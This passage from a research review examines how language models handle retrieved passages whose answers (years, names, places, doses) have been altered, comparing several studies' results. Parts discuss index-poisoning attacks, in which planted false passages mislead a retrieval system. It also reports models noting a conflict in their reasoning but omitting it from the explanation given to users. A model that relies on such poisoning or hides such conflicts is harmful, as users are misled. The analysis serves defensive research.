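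Part of the contrast may come from the mix of swaps. For numeric originals, six of the eight possible pairs substitute a textual answer, which is about the most obvious mismatch the method can produce. For textual originals, six of the twelve pairs substitute another textual type, and the model adopted those substitutes relatively easily. An average over all swaps is therefore likely to show the model keeping numeric originals more often, even if it has no particular tendency to keep dates. Comparing names replaced by numbers with numbers replaced by names would be fairer, but the paper's text does not give the ratios for names replaced by numbers.

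Another possibility is that a missing date is easier to reconstruct than a missing name. A passage about the First World War still points to the 1910s after the program has removed 1917, so a model guessing the year will sometimes be right. A guess at the name of an actor or a football club will seldom match. The scoring would count a correct guess as the original answer, and therefore as memorization. Asking the questions with the answer blanked out of the passage would show how much of the effect comes from guessing, but the type-swap experiment has no such control.

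The data suggest that familiarity with the answer plays a role, and they show that the kind of substitute matters. They can't separate the effect of expected answer type from that of implausibility, or show whether the model prefers stored dates or can more easily recall or guess them. Longpre and colleagues also report the matrix for only one reader model, trained on Natural Questions.

### Would this protect a system from planted falsehoods?

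Longpre and colleagues suggest that question-answering models may be partly, and inadvertently, robust to misinformation attacks such as index poisoning, in which an attacker plants false passages in the collection that the retriever searches. They limit this suggestion to attacks that try to elicit obviously false answers. Within that limit it is reasonable, because a model that replies "1917" when the planted answer is "the United Nations" has resisted the attack.

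But an attacker who wants a system to give the wrong date has little reason to plant an answer like that, and will normally supply another date. The 2021 reader was much easier to mislead with substitutes of the right type. Even on questions from its own training set, it gave the substitute more than twice as often as the original answer. That figure covers all entity types, so the ratio for dates alone may be higher or lower.

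The protection was also limited to familiar answers. When the answer is unfamiliar, a model can at best reject the planted one, and it may then invent another. The attacker fails to spread a particular falsehood, but the user still gets a wrong answer, which a high memorization ratio can hide. The experiment also doesn't show how often a retriever would select a planted passage, because the researchers bypassed the retriever.

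The remedy that the same paper proposes may weaken this kind of robustness. Training on altered passages almost stopped the model from reverting after same-type substitution, but Longpre and colleagues do not report how it affected the ratio for type swaps. The retrained model might also have begun to repeat answers of the wrong type. But every altered passage in its training had a substitute of the right type, so it might equally have learned to follow a passage that offers a suitable answer while still ignoring one that gives an organization when the question asks for a year.

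## Do later models resist changed years more than changed names and places?

Later models don't generally resist changed years more than changed names and places, and for facts about people they resist changed years much less. The best evidence comes from *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), which changed one attribute at a time and always replaced it with another value of the same kind, such as one birth year with another. The high figures for dates and numbers in 2021 came from substitutes of the wrong type. In the 2026 experiment, seven models gave the original birth year in at most 7% of their replies, while some gave the original country of a building in about 90%. The completion years of buildings are an exception, because two of the models still gave the original year more than half the time.

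### One false statement among true ones

Paraselli and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, mainly to find out whether a model treats a passage differently when the prompt shows a picture of an entity instead of naming it. When the prompt names the entity, the test is an ordinary knowledge conflict in text. The figures below come from that condition unless pictures are mentioned.

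The questions cover three domains. For celebrities, they ask about occupation, birth year or nationality. For buildings, they ask about the country, the completion year or the architect. For paintings and sculptures, they ask who made the work or which country it is in now.

Each prompt opens with a passage of three statements about an entity, one of which is false. A passage about the Eiffel Tower might give the right architect and completion year but place the tower in Japan. The passage is followed by a question that names the entity and asks for the altered fact. The researchers print a template that instructs the model to answer from "the context information and your knowledge", without specifying which should take priority.

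For a building, the researchers drew the substitute country at random from a pool of 20, the architect from 20 well-known architects, and the completion year from within 20 years of the true one. For an artwork, they drew from 20 artists and 20 countries. Some of the celebrity conflicts come from an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose example changes Elon Musk's birth year from 1971 to 1974 or 1979.

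Unlike Longpre and colleagues, Paraselli and colleagues tested baseline recall. They kept a prompt only if the model recognized the entity in a picture and, without a conflicting passage, answered the question correctly both from the name and from the picture. This left between about 1,100 and 2,600 of the 37,970 prompts, depending on the model.

A separate language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, then sorted the replies into original answers, substitute answers and other answers, counting paraphrases as matches. The published percentages are shares of all replies, not memorization ratios.

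The attributes only partly match the five entity types. Birth year and completion year are dates, the countries of buildings and artworks are locations, and architects and artists are persons. Nationalities and occupations fit none of the five types, because spaCy labels nationalities separately and occupations are common nouns. The dataset has no questions about organizations or plain numbers.

### Original answers by attribute

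The table gives the percentage of replies that repeated the original answer. Gemma is a family of open models from Google, Qwen is from Alibaba, and Ministral is from the French company Mistral. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Attribute changed | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Ministral 8B | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
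| Celebrity: birth year | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Celebrity: nationality | 4 | 2 | 27 | 70 | 8 | 49 | 56 |
| Celebrity: occupation | 10 | 12 | 26 | 43 | 14 | 49 | 60 |
| Building: country | 2 | 4 | 22 | 81 | 35 | 89 | 91 |
| Building: completion year | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 56 | 54 |
| Building: architect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| Artwork: artist | 6 | 13 | 4 | 24 | 15 | 26 | 37 |
| Artwork: current country | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

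Among the celebrity questions, every model gave the original answer at the lowest rate for birth year. The gap is widest in Qwen 32B, which gave the original birth year in two of 152 replies and the original nationality in 182 of 260. If models generally tended to hold on to dates, we would expect the opposite pattern. The evidence against such a tendency comes mostly from the Qwen and Ministral models, because the two Gemma models followed the passage almost every time on both attributes. Gemma 27B, for example, gave four original birth years and four original nationalities.

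The results for buildings are less one-sided. Models gave the original country most often, followed by the original completion year, and no model gave the original architect more often than the original year. Qwen 32B gave the original year in 17 of 132 replies and the original architect in none of 82. As in 2021, dates resisted change more than people's names, though less than places.

A model's behaviour on one kind of year is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Ministral 14B gave the original birth year in 7 of 100 replies and the original completion year in 25 of 46. For Ministral 8B, the counts were 0 of 34 and 18 of 32.

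Results for locations vary just as much. Ministral 8B gave the original country in 89% of replies about buildings and 8% of replies about artworks. The choice of substitutes is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers drew them at random from a pool of 20 countries in both cases. The passage about an artwork may be easier to accept because an artwork, unlike almost any building, can move to a museum abroad. The Gemma models, however, gave similar results for both.

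Results also varied within the person category. Qwen 72B gave the original artist in 79 of 544 replies and the original architect in none of 136.

The model mattered as much as the attribute. Across all eight attributes, Ministral 8B gave the original answer in 39% of replies and Gemma 12B in 5%. Size alone does not explain the differences between models. For the country of a building, Qwen gave the original answer in 22% of replies at 7 billion parameters, 81% at 32 billion and 35% at 72 billion. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, saw this share rise steadily with size in T5.

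The overall figures don't show how much the results differ between attributes. Ministral 8B would seem to always follow the passage if it were tested only on birth years, but to barely use it if it were tested only on the countries of buildings.

### Small samples and different entities

Some percentages in the table are based on very few replies. The 30% for architects in Ministral 8B is three replies out of ten, so chance could explain why it is lower than that model's 56% for completion years. Ministral 14B provides stronger evidence of the same difference, with 5 of 38 replies for architects and 25 of 46 for completion years.

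The difference between birth years and completion years is large enough to be clear despite the small samples. If the replies were independent, 18 of 32 for completion years would be compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 72%, and none of 34 for birth years with a rate up to about 10%. But the replies are probably not independent, because each person or building seems to have two prompts per attribute. The 476 celebrities have 952 prompts per attribute, and the reported counts of surviving prompts are all even. The 32 prompts about completion years therefore probably concern only 16 buildings, and the ten about architects only five. A model that rejects one false year for a building is likely to reject another, so the real uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest.

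The figures for different attributes also come from different entities. Ministral 8B recognized the building in 194 prompts for each of the three building attributes. Of those, 178 passed the recall test for country, 32 for completion year and 10 for architect. The 89% for countries therefore includes many buildings whose completion year the model did not know. Comparing only buildings for which a model knew all three facts would remove this problem, but would leave at most five buildings for Ministral 8B. More buildings would remain for larger models, but Paraselli and colleagues do not report such a comparison for them.

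A name can also hint at the answer. A model asked which country Cologne Cathedral is in can infer "Germany" from the city's name, even if it has stored nothing about the cathedral. Many personal names suggest a nationality in the same way, but no name reveals a year of birth. The true statements in the passage may help too, since the architect's name can narrow down the country. Such hints could raise the figures for nationality and for the countries of buildings even if models have not stored those facts more strongly. They would not explain why models resisted changes to occupations, which names seldom reveal.

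The size of the change may also matter. A false completion year is at most 20 years out, and Musk's false birth years are only a few years out, but a random country may be on another continent. Models might accept a changed year because it is close to the true one. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the Ministral models rejected about half of the false completion years.

The prompt's format also had a large effect. Paraselli and colleagues repeated the test with instructions to reason before answering and two worked examples, one that followed the passage and one that kept to the stored fact. With all attributes combined, Ministral 8B's share of original answers fell from 32% to 2.5%, while Gemma 12B's rose from about 4% to 15%. Some of the contrast between the two families therefore comes from how the prompt asks for the answer. The researchers don't break these results down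 by attribute, so it is unknown whether the order of attributes also changed.

### How a passage may suppress recall

Paraselli and colleagues also looked for the process inside the model that determines whether it answers from the passage or from the stored fact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention carries information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Earlier research had traced factual recall to the feed-forward layers at the tokens of an entity's name. As the model processes "Eiffel Tower", these layers add stored facts about the tower, and attention later picks out the fact needed to answer the question.

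According to Paraselli and colleagues, a contradicting passage interferes with this recall. Attention from the name back to the passage picks up the conflict, and the feed-forward layers then contribute less of what the model has stored. The researchers tested this on the smallest model of each family, using the questions about occupations, the countries of buildings and artists. They measured the model's preference with the margin

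M = log P(original answer) − log P(substitute answer)

which is positive when the model finds the original answer more probable.

The researchers first switched off five consecutive feed-forward layers at the tokens of the name. This changed M relatively little when the entity appeared as text, so those layers were apparently adding little stored knowledge in the presence of a conflict. To rule out the possibility that the layers never contribute much for a written name, the researchers left them on and stopped the name's tokens from attending to the passage. M then moved strongly toward the original answer. Most of that movement disappeared when they also put back the feed-forward outputs recorded in the normal run, so the passage had been reducing what the feed-forward layers contributed. Because the researchers intervened in the model, this is good evidence of cause and effect, at least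 for the models and attributes they tested.

When the prompt showed a picture instead of a name, most models gave the original answer more often. When asked for the country of a building, Gemma 12B went from giving it 2% of the time to 83%. The researchers attribute this to models needing more layers to work out what a picture shows, by which point the feed-forward layers have already supplied the stored fact. Birth years were again an exception, and models gave the original year in at most 5% of replies even with pictures.

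Paraselli and colleagues repeat the layer test for birth years in an appendix. Switching off the feed-forward layers did not move the models toward the substitute year, whether the prompt gave a name or a picture. The researchers suggest that models may store birth years differently from other facts, or may not store them at all. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their filter, which kept only birth years the model had recalled correctly without a conflicting passage.

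The passage may also have suppressed recall of birth years so thoroughly that switching off the layers had nothing left to remove. Something similar happened in Gemma 27B on the main attributes. Switching off its feed-forward layers had a much smaller effect than in the other models, even with pictures, but blocking attention to the passage pushed its answers back toward the stored facts, which showed that the passage had suppressed recall for both names and pictures. Blocking attention in the birth-year prompts would test this explanation, but the appendix reports only the layer test.

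The mechanism explains the contrast between names and pictures better than the contrast between attributes. These models process text from left to right and the name comes before the question, so the attribute being asked about cannot affect how they process the name. The processing can still vary with which statement in the passage is false, and some stored facts may survive suppression better than others. The experiments do not explain why Ministral 8B kept 89% of buildings' countries but none of the birth years when the prompt named the entity.

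### Closed models and other recent comparisons

All seven models have open weights, and Paraselli and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not apply to much larger proprietary models. Other recent experiments on those larger models give less detail about types of answer, partly because the models follow a simple contradicting passage almost every time, which leaves little room for differences between types.

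In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Most of the questions are about a creative work's director, genre or author, so they don't test dates.

Jeripity Venkata contrasts such results with those of 2021, when models supposedly ignored the passage about 47% of the time. That figure looks like a misreading, since in Chen's thesis 47% is the share of replies that gave the substitute answer. Newer models still follow false statements much more often than older ones did, but the older models ignored the passage less often than this comparison implies.

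A test with tables comes closer to comparing types, since it changes dates and measurements as well as places. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, altered a football database, including the capitals of countries and players' citizenship, dates of birth and heights. They told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite both scored 100% on 61 questions that required reading one row of the altered tables, so they resisted neither changed dates nor changed places on these questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller open model, dropped from 89% on the true tables to 69% on the altered ones.

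The closed models did less well when they had to combine tables, for example to look up a player's country and then a fact about that country. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 95% on such questions with the true tables and 85% with the altered ones. On questions that also required comparing records or putting them in order of time, its score fell from 77% to 58%. Wang and Liu read the explanations behind changed answers and found that the model had often justified its answer with real-world knowledge. Their scores combine all the altered attributes, so it isn't clear whether the model fell back on familiar countries more often than familiar dates. Comparing types of changes in current closed models would probably require these harder questions, since the models give too few original answers on the easy ones.

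Company facts would also suit the comparison. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked GPT-5, two smaller GPT-5 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Llama models about companies' founding years, headquarters, industries and key people. The misleading context was the opening paragraph of another company's Wikipedia article, with the name of the company in question inserted. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the larger models generally resisted better.

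This method is less suited to comparing types of fact than changing one fact at a time. The inserted paragraph makes the whole description false, but it may not mention a founding year or a chief executive. If it leaves out a fact, a question about that fact tests distraction rather than conflict. The rate at which passages misled a model also includes every change from a right answer to a wrong one, even when the passage does not support the wrong answer. Havaldar and Santus designed the study to compare stock markets, and found that models knew less about companies in smaller markets even before any passage misled them.

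On the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, the closed model GPT-4o mini gave the original answer to 54% of multiple-choice questions about altered attributes and the substitute to 43%. The questions came with pictures, and pictures led several of the models that Paraselli and colleagues tested to give the original answer more often. The original answer was also one of the four options, which may have reminded the model of it. Both percentages combine attributes such as nationality, occupation and birth year. If GPT-4o mini behaved like the open models, its figure for birth years could be far below 54%.

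Other collections have separate results for several relations but none for dates. Fouilhé and colleagues added five relations to their prompts about capitals, including a book's author and a company's headquarters. All the answers are names or common nouns.

The conflicts that Ju and colleagues built could fill some of these gaps. They labelled every altered passage by type, giving about 32,600 conflicts over persons, 18,300 over organizations, 12,100 over dates and 7,900 over plain numbers. Samples of that size would remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 10 or 30 replies. The results would still need sorting by specific fact, such as birth year or completion year, as well as by type, since an average over all dates would mix these facts together.

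## Does it matter how plausible the replacement is?

Plausibility matters in two ways. Models generally follow a passage less often the further its false value is from the one they learned, and more often when the rest of the passage fits the false value. The two effects are hard to separate in a substitution experiment, because a year that is far off also tends to clash with the sentences around it. They also make it hard to compare types of answer, since a shift of 60 years and a comical surname have no common scale.

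### Moving a value step by step

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *How faithful are RAG models?*, measured how much a value can be changed before models stop adopting it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved passages. Their ClashEval question set has 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, numbers in the news, years, people's names and cities. The rates describe models from 2024 or earlier, but few later experiments vary the size of the change so systematically.

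The researchers recorded the model's answer to each question without a passage, then asked again with a passage they had altered by a set amount. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years in steps of 20, up to a century in either direction. Names and cities can't be scaled this way, so a language model wrote a slightly changed, a significantly changed and a comical version of each. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

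For numbers and years, the distance between the value in the passage, v, and the model's own answer, v₀, is

numbers: d = |log(v / v₀)|

years: d = |v − v₀|

GPT-4 followed the context less often as the change grew in all six domains. GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral-7B showed the same trend where they gave usable answers. The decline can be uneven, as Wu and colleagues' printed examples for GPT-4 show. These include questions about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults and the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives.

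| Question | Value in the passage | Distance from GPT-4's own answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (own answer: 20 mg) | 3 mg | factor of 6.7 below | 20 mg |
| | 12 mg | factor of 1.7 below | 20 mg |
| | 30 mg, unaltered | factor of 1.5 above | 30 mg |
| | 45 mg | factor of 2.25 above | 45 mg |
| | 300 mg | factor of 15 above | 20 mg |
| Year (own answer: 1975) | 1899 | 76 years | 1975 |
| | 1965 | 10 years | 1965 |
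| | 1976, unaltered | 1 year | 1976 |
| | 1987 | 12 years | 1977 |
| | 2053 | 78 years | 1975 |

GPT-4 rejected the extreme doses and years, as the general trend would suggest. But it also rejected 12 mg and accepted 45 mg, although 12 mg is closer to its own answer of 20 mg on a logarithmic scale (a base-ten difference of 0.22, against 0.35 for 45 mg). When it rejected a dose, it went back to 20 mg, which was wrong according to the reference. ClashEval counts this as the model preferring its own knowledge. Under Longpre and colleagues' scoring, it would count as "other", because the passage originally gave 30 mg.

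When the passage gave 1987, the model replied 1977, which matches neither the passage nor the model's own answer. The years in this example are shifted by 11 and 77, rather than in the steps of 20 that the paper describes. Steps of 20 would leave out errors of a year or two, which are probably the most common in real documents.

In two examples with comical replacement names, GPT-4 gave the correct answer with the altered passage but a wrong one without any passage. Asked for Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a tennis tournament, it answered Tatiana Poutchek without a passage. When the passage had "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct name, Sandy Gumulya. In the other example, it answered Kharkiv without a passage but Simferopol when the passage had "Simpsonsopolis". It seems to have repaired the distorted names, perhaps from their spelling or from other details in the passages. A lower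 following rate for comical names may therefore partly reflect how easily the original names can be recovered.

### Results by domain

Wu and colleagues give figures in their text for how often models were right in each domain, both without a passage and with the correct one. They show how often models followed changes of different sizes only in plots. The table lists the accuracy figures for GPT-4o. Its last column gives a slope for the earlier GPT-4, which measures how strongly the rate of following the changed passage depended on the model's confidence in its own answer. A slope of −0.45 means that this rate fell by about 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

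| Domain | GPT-4o correct, no passage | GPT-4o correct, true passage | GPT-4 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 86.3% | −0.26 |
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 92.1% | −0.18 |
| News figures | 8.8% | 97.1% | −0.10 |
| Years | 54.0% | 99.0% | −0.45 |
| Names | 44.5% | 99.0% | −0.13 |
| Cities | 57.5% | 92.5% | −0.28 |

When the passage was correct, GPT-4o did equally well on years and names, so it had no general difficulty extracting years from a document. It did worst on doses, missing the answer in almost 14% of cases even with a correct passage. Some of its apparent resistance to altered doses may therefore be ordinary error.

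Years have the steepest slope, and this holds in GPT-3.5 too, where the slope is −0.71 for years and −0.11 for names. The slope measures how much confidence matters, and a domain with a steep slope can still have a high following rate, so models did not necessarily follow false years less often than false names. The altered years also included many that a confident model could easily reject, whereas a slight change such as Sandra for Sandy is easy to miss.

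Wu and colleagues found that, across all domains, when the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both adopted the passage's answer about 90% of the time. Both models therefore distinguished between correct and incorrect passages, but Claude Opus did so much better than GPT-4o.

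Another table in the paper lists these error rates as half as high, at 30.4% and 15.7%, apparently because they are shares of all test cases, including the half in which the passage was right. If so, the comparable rates for the other models are about 40% for Claude Sonnet, 49% for Gemini 1.5, 53% for Llama 3 and 63% for GPT-3.5.

Newer models still adopt many false answers. In *FutureBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 did so for 42.7% of items from before its training cutoff, and GPT-4.1-Mini for 82.1%. Those items are not graded by plausibility, so the figures show how often newer models adopt false answers overall, but not how plausibility affects that rate.

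### Why ClashEval cannot rank the types of answer

Averaging the following rates within each domain would give results that depend on which changes the researchers chose, so a difference between the averages for years and names wouldn't by itself show that models resist one kind of change more than the other. If the researchers had moved years by one to five instead of 20 to 100, models would probably have followed the false years more often, and the same models would have looked less resistant to changed years.

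A tenfold dose, a 60-year shift and a comical surname are alike only in that each seems a large change for its type. Even within one domain, the same multiplier can affect plausibility differently. Another printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds. That would require a speed of over 200 metres per second, so a program probably dropped the minutes when extracting the time from a table. Multiplying the time by ten, the largest change in the experiment, made the passage more plausible. The result was 8 minutes 10 seconds, which is still too fast for a human but much closer to a real race, and GPT-4 accepted it.

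Years have a similar problem, because a wrong year that is further from the correct one is not always less plausible. The men's football World Cup has been held every four years for decades, so moving the 2018 final to 2014 can be more plausible than moving it to 2017, when there was no final. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found a hint of this effect in questions containing wrong years. Accuracy fell less when the year was off by five than when it was off by one or ten, and the paper suggests that recurring events such as elections may be the reason.

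A researcher could put substitute names and years on a common scale by recording the probability the model assigns to each substitute without a passage, P(a′ | q), and then comparing names and years with equal probabilities. This would make the comparison fairer but not perfect, because a question about a year in the twentieth century has only a hundred possible answers, while a question about a person may have thousands. An ordinary wrong name will therefore often have a lower probability than an ordinary wrong year, even if a human reader would find both believable.

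*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) measures plausibility as the model perceives it, although its task is writing text from structured facts, not answering questions. False facts lowered the quality rating by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 graded the text. The drop was three to four times larger when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the grader. Measuring plausibility carefully is of limited use if the size of the effect depends that much on which model grades the text.

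### Newer tests of graded changes

Several recent experiments vary how wrong a date or number is, but most do not put these graded false values into a passage. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) compared how models score a fact in a year when it was true and in a year when it was not. For some facts, which the models seemed to have learned very well, the right year won at least 95% of the comparisons. Among the failures on these facts, 28% involved years further away than those just outside the true period, and 9% involved years at least three times as far out as that. A model that scores the right year higher in nearly every comparison can apparently still favor an obviously wrong year occasionally.

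*NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims that models had to judge true or false. Llama 3.3 70B correctly rejected 93.7% of the false claims in their original form, 96.5% with the number approximated, and 96.7% with a random number in its place. The kind of change made almost no difference, but these claims were already false, so there was little room for a larger error to make them easier to reject.

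The clearest recent evidence that plausibility affects current models comes from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), though it does not concern numbers. Models were given passages that agreed with what they had learned, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model has learned that a boulder from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one is a dance party.

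The plausibility of the contradiction affected GPT-5.2 whether it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge or from the passage. When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its score fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 71.8% with absurd contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Plausibility made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

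These passages differ in more than plausibility. The plausible contradictions came from existing datasets, with real contexts and checked answers, while GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the absurd ones. Some plausible contradictions may have been true, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reasons to adopt them. The comparison also changes both the answer and the passage, so it cannot show which one made the difference.

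### Absurd passages that models accept

Models sometimes accept a replacement even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a poison. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with, for example, a bowling ball than with the comparison treatment.

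The models chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments more often without the trial reports than with them, so they could sometimes recognize that the treatment made no sense. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the evidence supported. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, every model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. In one reply, a model did question a trial of cocaine as part of HIV treatment. In another, a model said "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material, and in a third, a model calculated the result for "the ladder arm" of a trial without comment.

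This seems to contradict ClashEval, but the tasks differ. Mo and colleagues replaced the treatment in the question as well as in the evidence. A model asked for the dose of olanzapine has a stored dose to fall back on. A model asked how ladders compare with standard care has learned no answer, so it can only follow the evidence or decline to commit. Implausibility therefore seems to matter most when the model has another answer available. This fits the nonsensical type swaps of 2021, where high memorization ratios appeared only for familiar answers.

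A model also has to notice a contradiction before it can act on it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a conflict, but models mentioned it in only about a third of their replies. Replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the model's original answer. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Noticing a conflict may help a model keep its answer, but the association could also arise because a model that keeps its answer has to explain why it disagrees with the passage.

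### What a substitution leaves behind

Replacing an answer everywhere it appears can leave other clues to it. Suppose a passage says that the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, over two years after the war started. If 1917 is changed to 1950, a reader who knows that the war began in the summer of 1914 can still work out the original year, because the first April more than two years later was in 1917.

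Replacing a name can also leave clues to the original in the passage. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not update pronouns or abbreviations. If a man's name replaces a woman's, the passage may still call him "she", and an organization's initials can remain after its full name is replaced. Their data also includes "Amritsar, Illinois", where the state still indicates an American city.

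More thorough editing reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced every mention of the answer, including those in titles, and kept a passage only if another model gave the old answer from the original version and the new answer from the altered one. This left 942 pairs from one dataset and 674 from another. The paper still warns of "residual leakage", in which the altered passage implies the original answer through a translation, part of a name or an unchanged fact. A passage can pass the check if the checking model misses such a clue, but a model with more knowledge may still use it.

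Large changes generally contradict more of these leftover details than small ones do. Changing the year of American entry from 1917 to 1918 would still fit "over two years after the war started", but changing it to 1950 would not. This offers another explanation for ClashEval's results. Models may follow the passage less often when the change is larger because the new value is further from what they learned, or because the passage contradicts itself more obviously. Both explanations may apply to a year like 2053.

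### Fluent passages written for the false answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested whether this incoherence explains why models ignored altered passages. They asked a model a question without a passage and had it write down the background that supported its answer. They then made two kinds of passage that contradicted the answer. One was the model's own text with the answer replaced by another entity of the same type. The other was a new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support the substitute answer.

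One passage, edited to call London the American capital, still lists the Washington Monument among the city's sights. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The monument's name still points to the original answer, and London is well known to be in another country. The models mostly kept their stored answers when given edited passages like this, but mostly switched to the substitute when given newly written passages for the same questions. One of the new passages calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes its royal palace, its museums and an official government website that lists it as the capital.

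The change was large. When two passages contradicted the stored answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across eight models, including GPT-4 (9,544 usable questions) and ChatGPT (over 7,900). Xie and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which models kept their stored answer despite a newly written passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the claim contradicted common sense or the question strongly suggested the answer.

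*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models almost always gave the passage's answer after reading a coherent false paragraph. Fouilhé and colleagues also included coherent passages in their comparison of 31 models.

This is strong evidence that the way researchers make a conflict affects the result, and that the 2021 ratios don't show how models treat false documents in general. It is weaker evidence that leftover traces are the reason, because the new passages removed the traces but also added support, such as the palace and the website in Néma. That support can matter a great deal. In a separate test, ChatGPT was given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, and it chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer, the figure fell to 18.8%. A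 bare answer contains no traces of the old one, so the loss of support alone was enough to make the model favor its stored answer in that test.

The altered passages were also unusually unfavourable to the substitute. The model had originally written them to support its stored answer, so they probably contained more details pointing to that answer than a typical encyclopedia article would. To separate the effect of these leftover details from the effect of arguments for the substitute, one could remove the details without adding any new argument, for example by deleting the Washington Monument from the sentence about London.

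*MemoReason* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of leaving some original entities in place. It replaced a growing share of the entities in a document with fictitious ones and asked models reasoning questions about the text. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on fully fictitious documents than on factual ones. But accuracy partly recovered once more than half of the entities were fictitious, so documents that mixed familiar and invented entities could be harder than wholly invented ones. Changing only one answer in a document also creates such a mixture.

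### Do dates leave more traces than names?

One hypothesis is that replacing a date leaves more traces of the original in the passage than replacing a name does, which would help to explain why models sometimes seem to resist changed dates. Events in a passage have an order, and writers often describe them relative to one another, with ages, durations and phrases like "the following year". A program that searches for "1917" and replaces it will leave "two years later" unchanged. Plain numbers can have the same problem when a passage also gives a total or percentage that depends on them.

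Whether a changed date creates more inconsistencies in a passage than a changed name probably depends on the passage and on the size of the shift. A birth year may appear once in a short biography with nothing else that depends on it, whereas a person's name may be tied to a spouse, a nationality, a profession and the titles of several books. A small shift in a date also often contradicts nothing.

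The results of Paraselli and colleagues fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it. Their passages had only three statements, which left little room for clues to a birth year, and models hardly ever answered with the original birth year. But weak memory of birth years would produce the same results.

Xie and colleagues and *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* cannot settle the matter because their questions cover relations such as capitals, authors and company founders, but not dates or numbers. The benchmark in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) is closer to what a test would need, since it has separate sets of altered names and altered times. However, a language model wrote the alterations and may have removed the clues in question.

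Researchers could test directly how much the rest of a passage reveals the original answer by blanking out that answer, giving the people and events invented names so that the model can't rely on recall, and asking it to fill in the gap. If the model recovered years more often than names, dates would leave more usable clues. Correcting those clues to match the substitute should then make models follow changed years more often, and the increase should be larger than the same correction produces for names.

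## Is it the type of answer, or how well the model knows the fact?

How well a model knows a fact affects whether it keeps its answer, and many comparisons between types of answer don't control for this. If a model knows few of the dates in a test but most of the places, it will seem to give up dates more easily, even if the type of answer makes no difference.

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 200 questions about years and 200 about places, each with a passage that gives a false answer. The model has stored the answers to 80 of the year questions and 160 of the place questions. It keeps a quarter of its stored answers of each type and otherwise gives the passage's answer.

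| Invented example | Years | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Answers the model knows | 80 | 160 |
| Original answers it gives | 20 | 40 |
| Original answers, share of all questions | 10% | 20% |
| Original answers, share of known facts | 25% | 25% |

The model gives the original answer for 10% of changed years and 20% of changed places, so it appears twice as resistant to changed places, although its resistance to contradiction is the same for both types. The memorization ratio doesn't reveal this problem. Every reply here is either the original or the substitute answer, so the ratio is the same as the rate of original answers.

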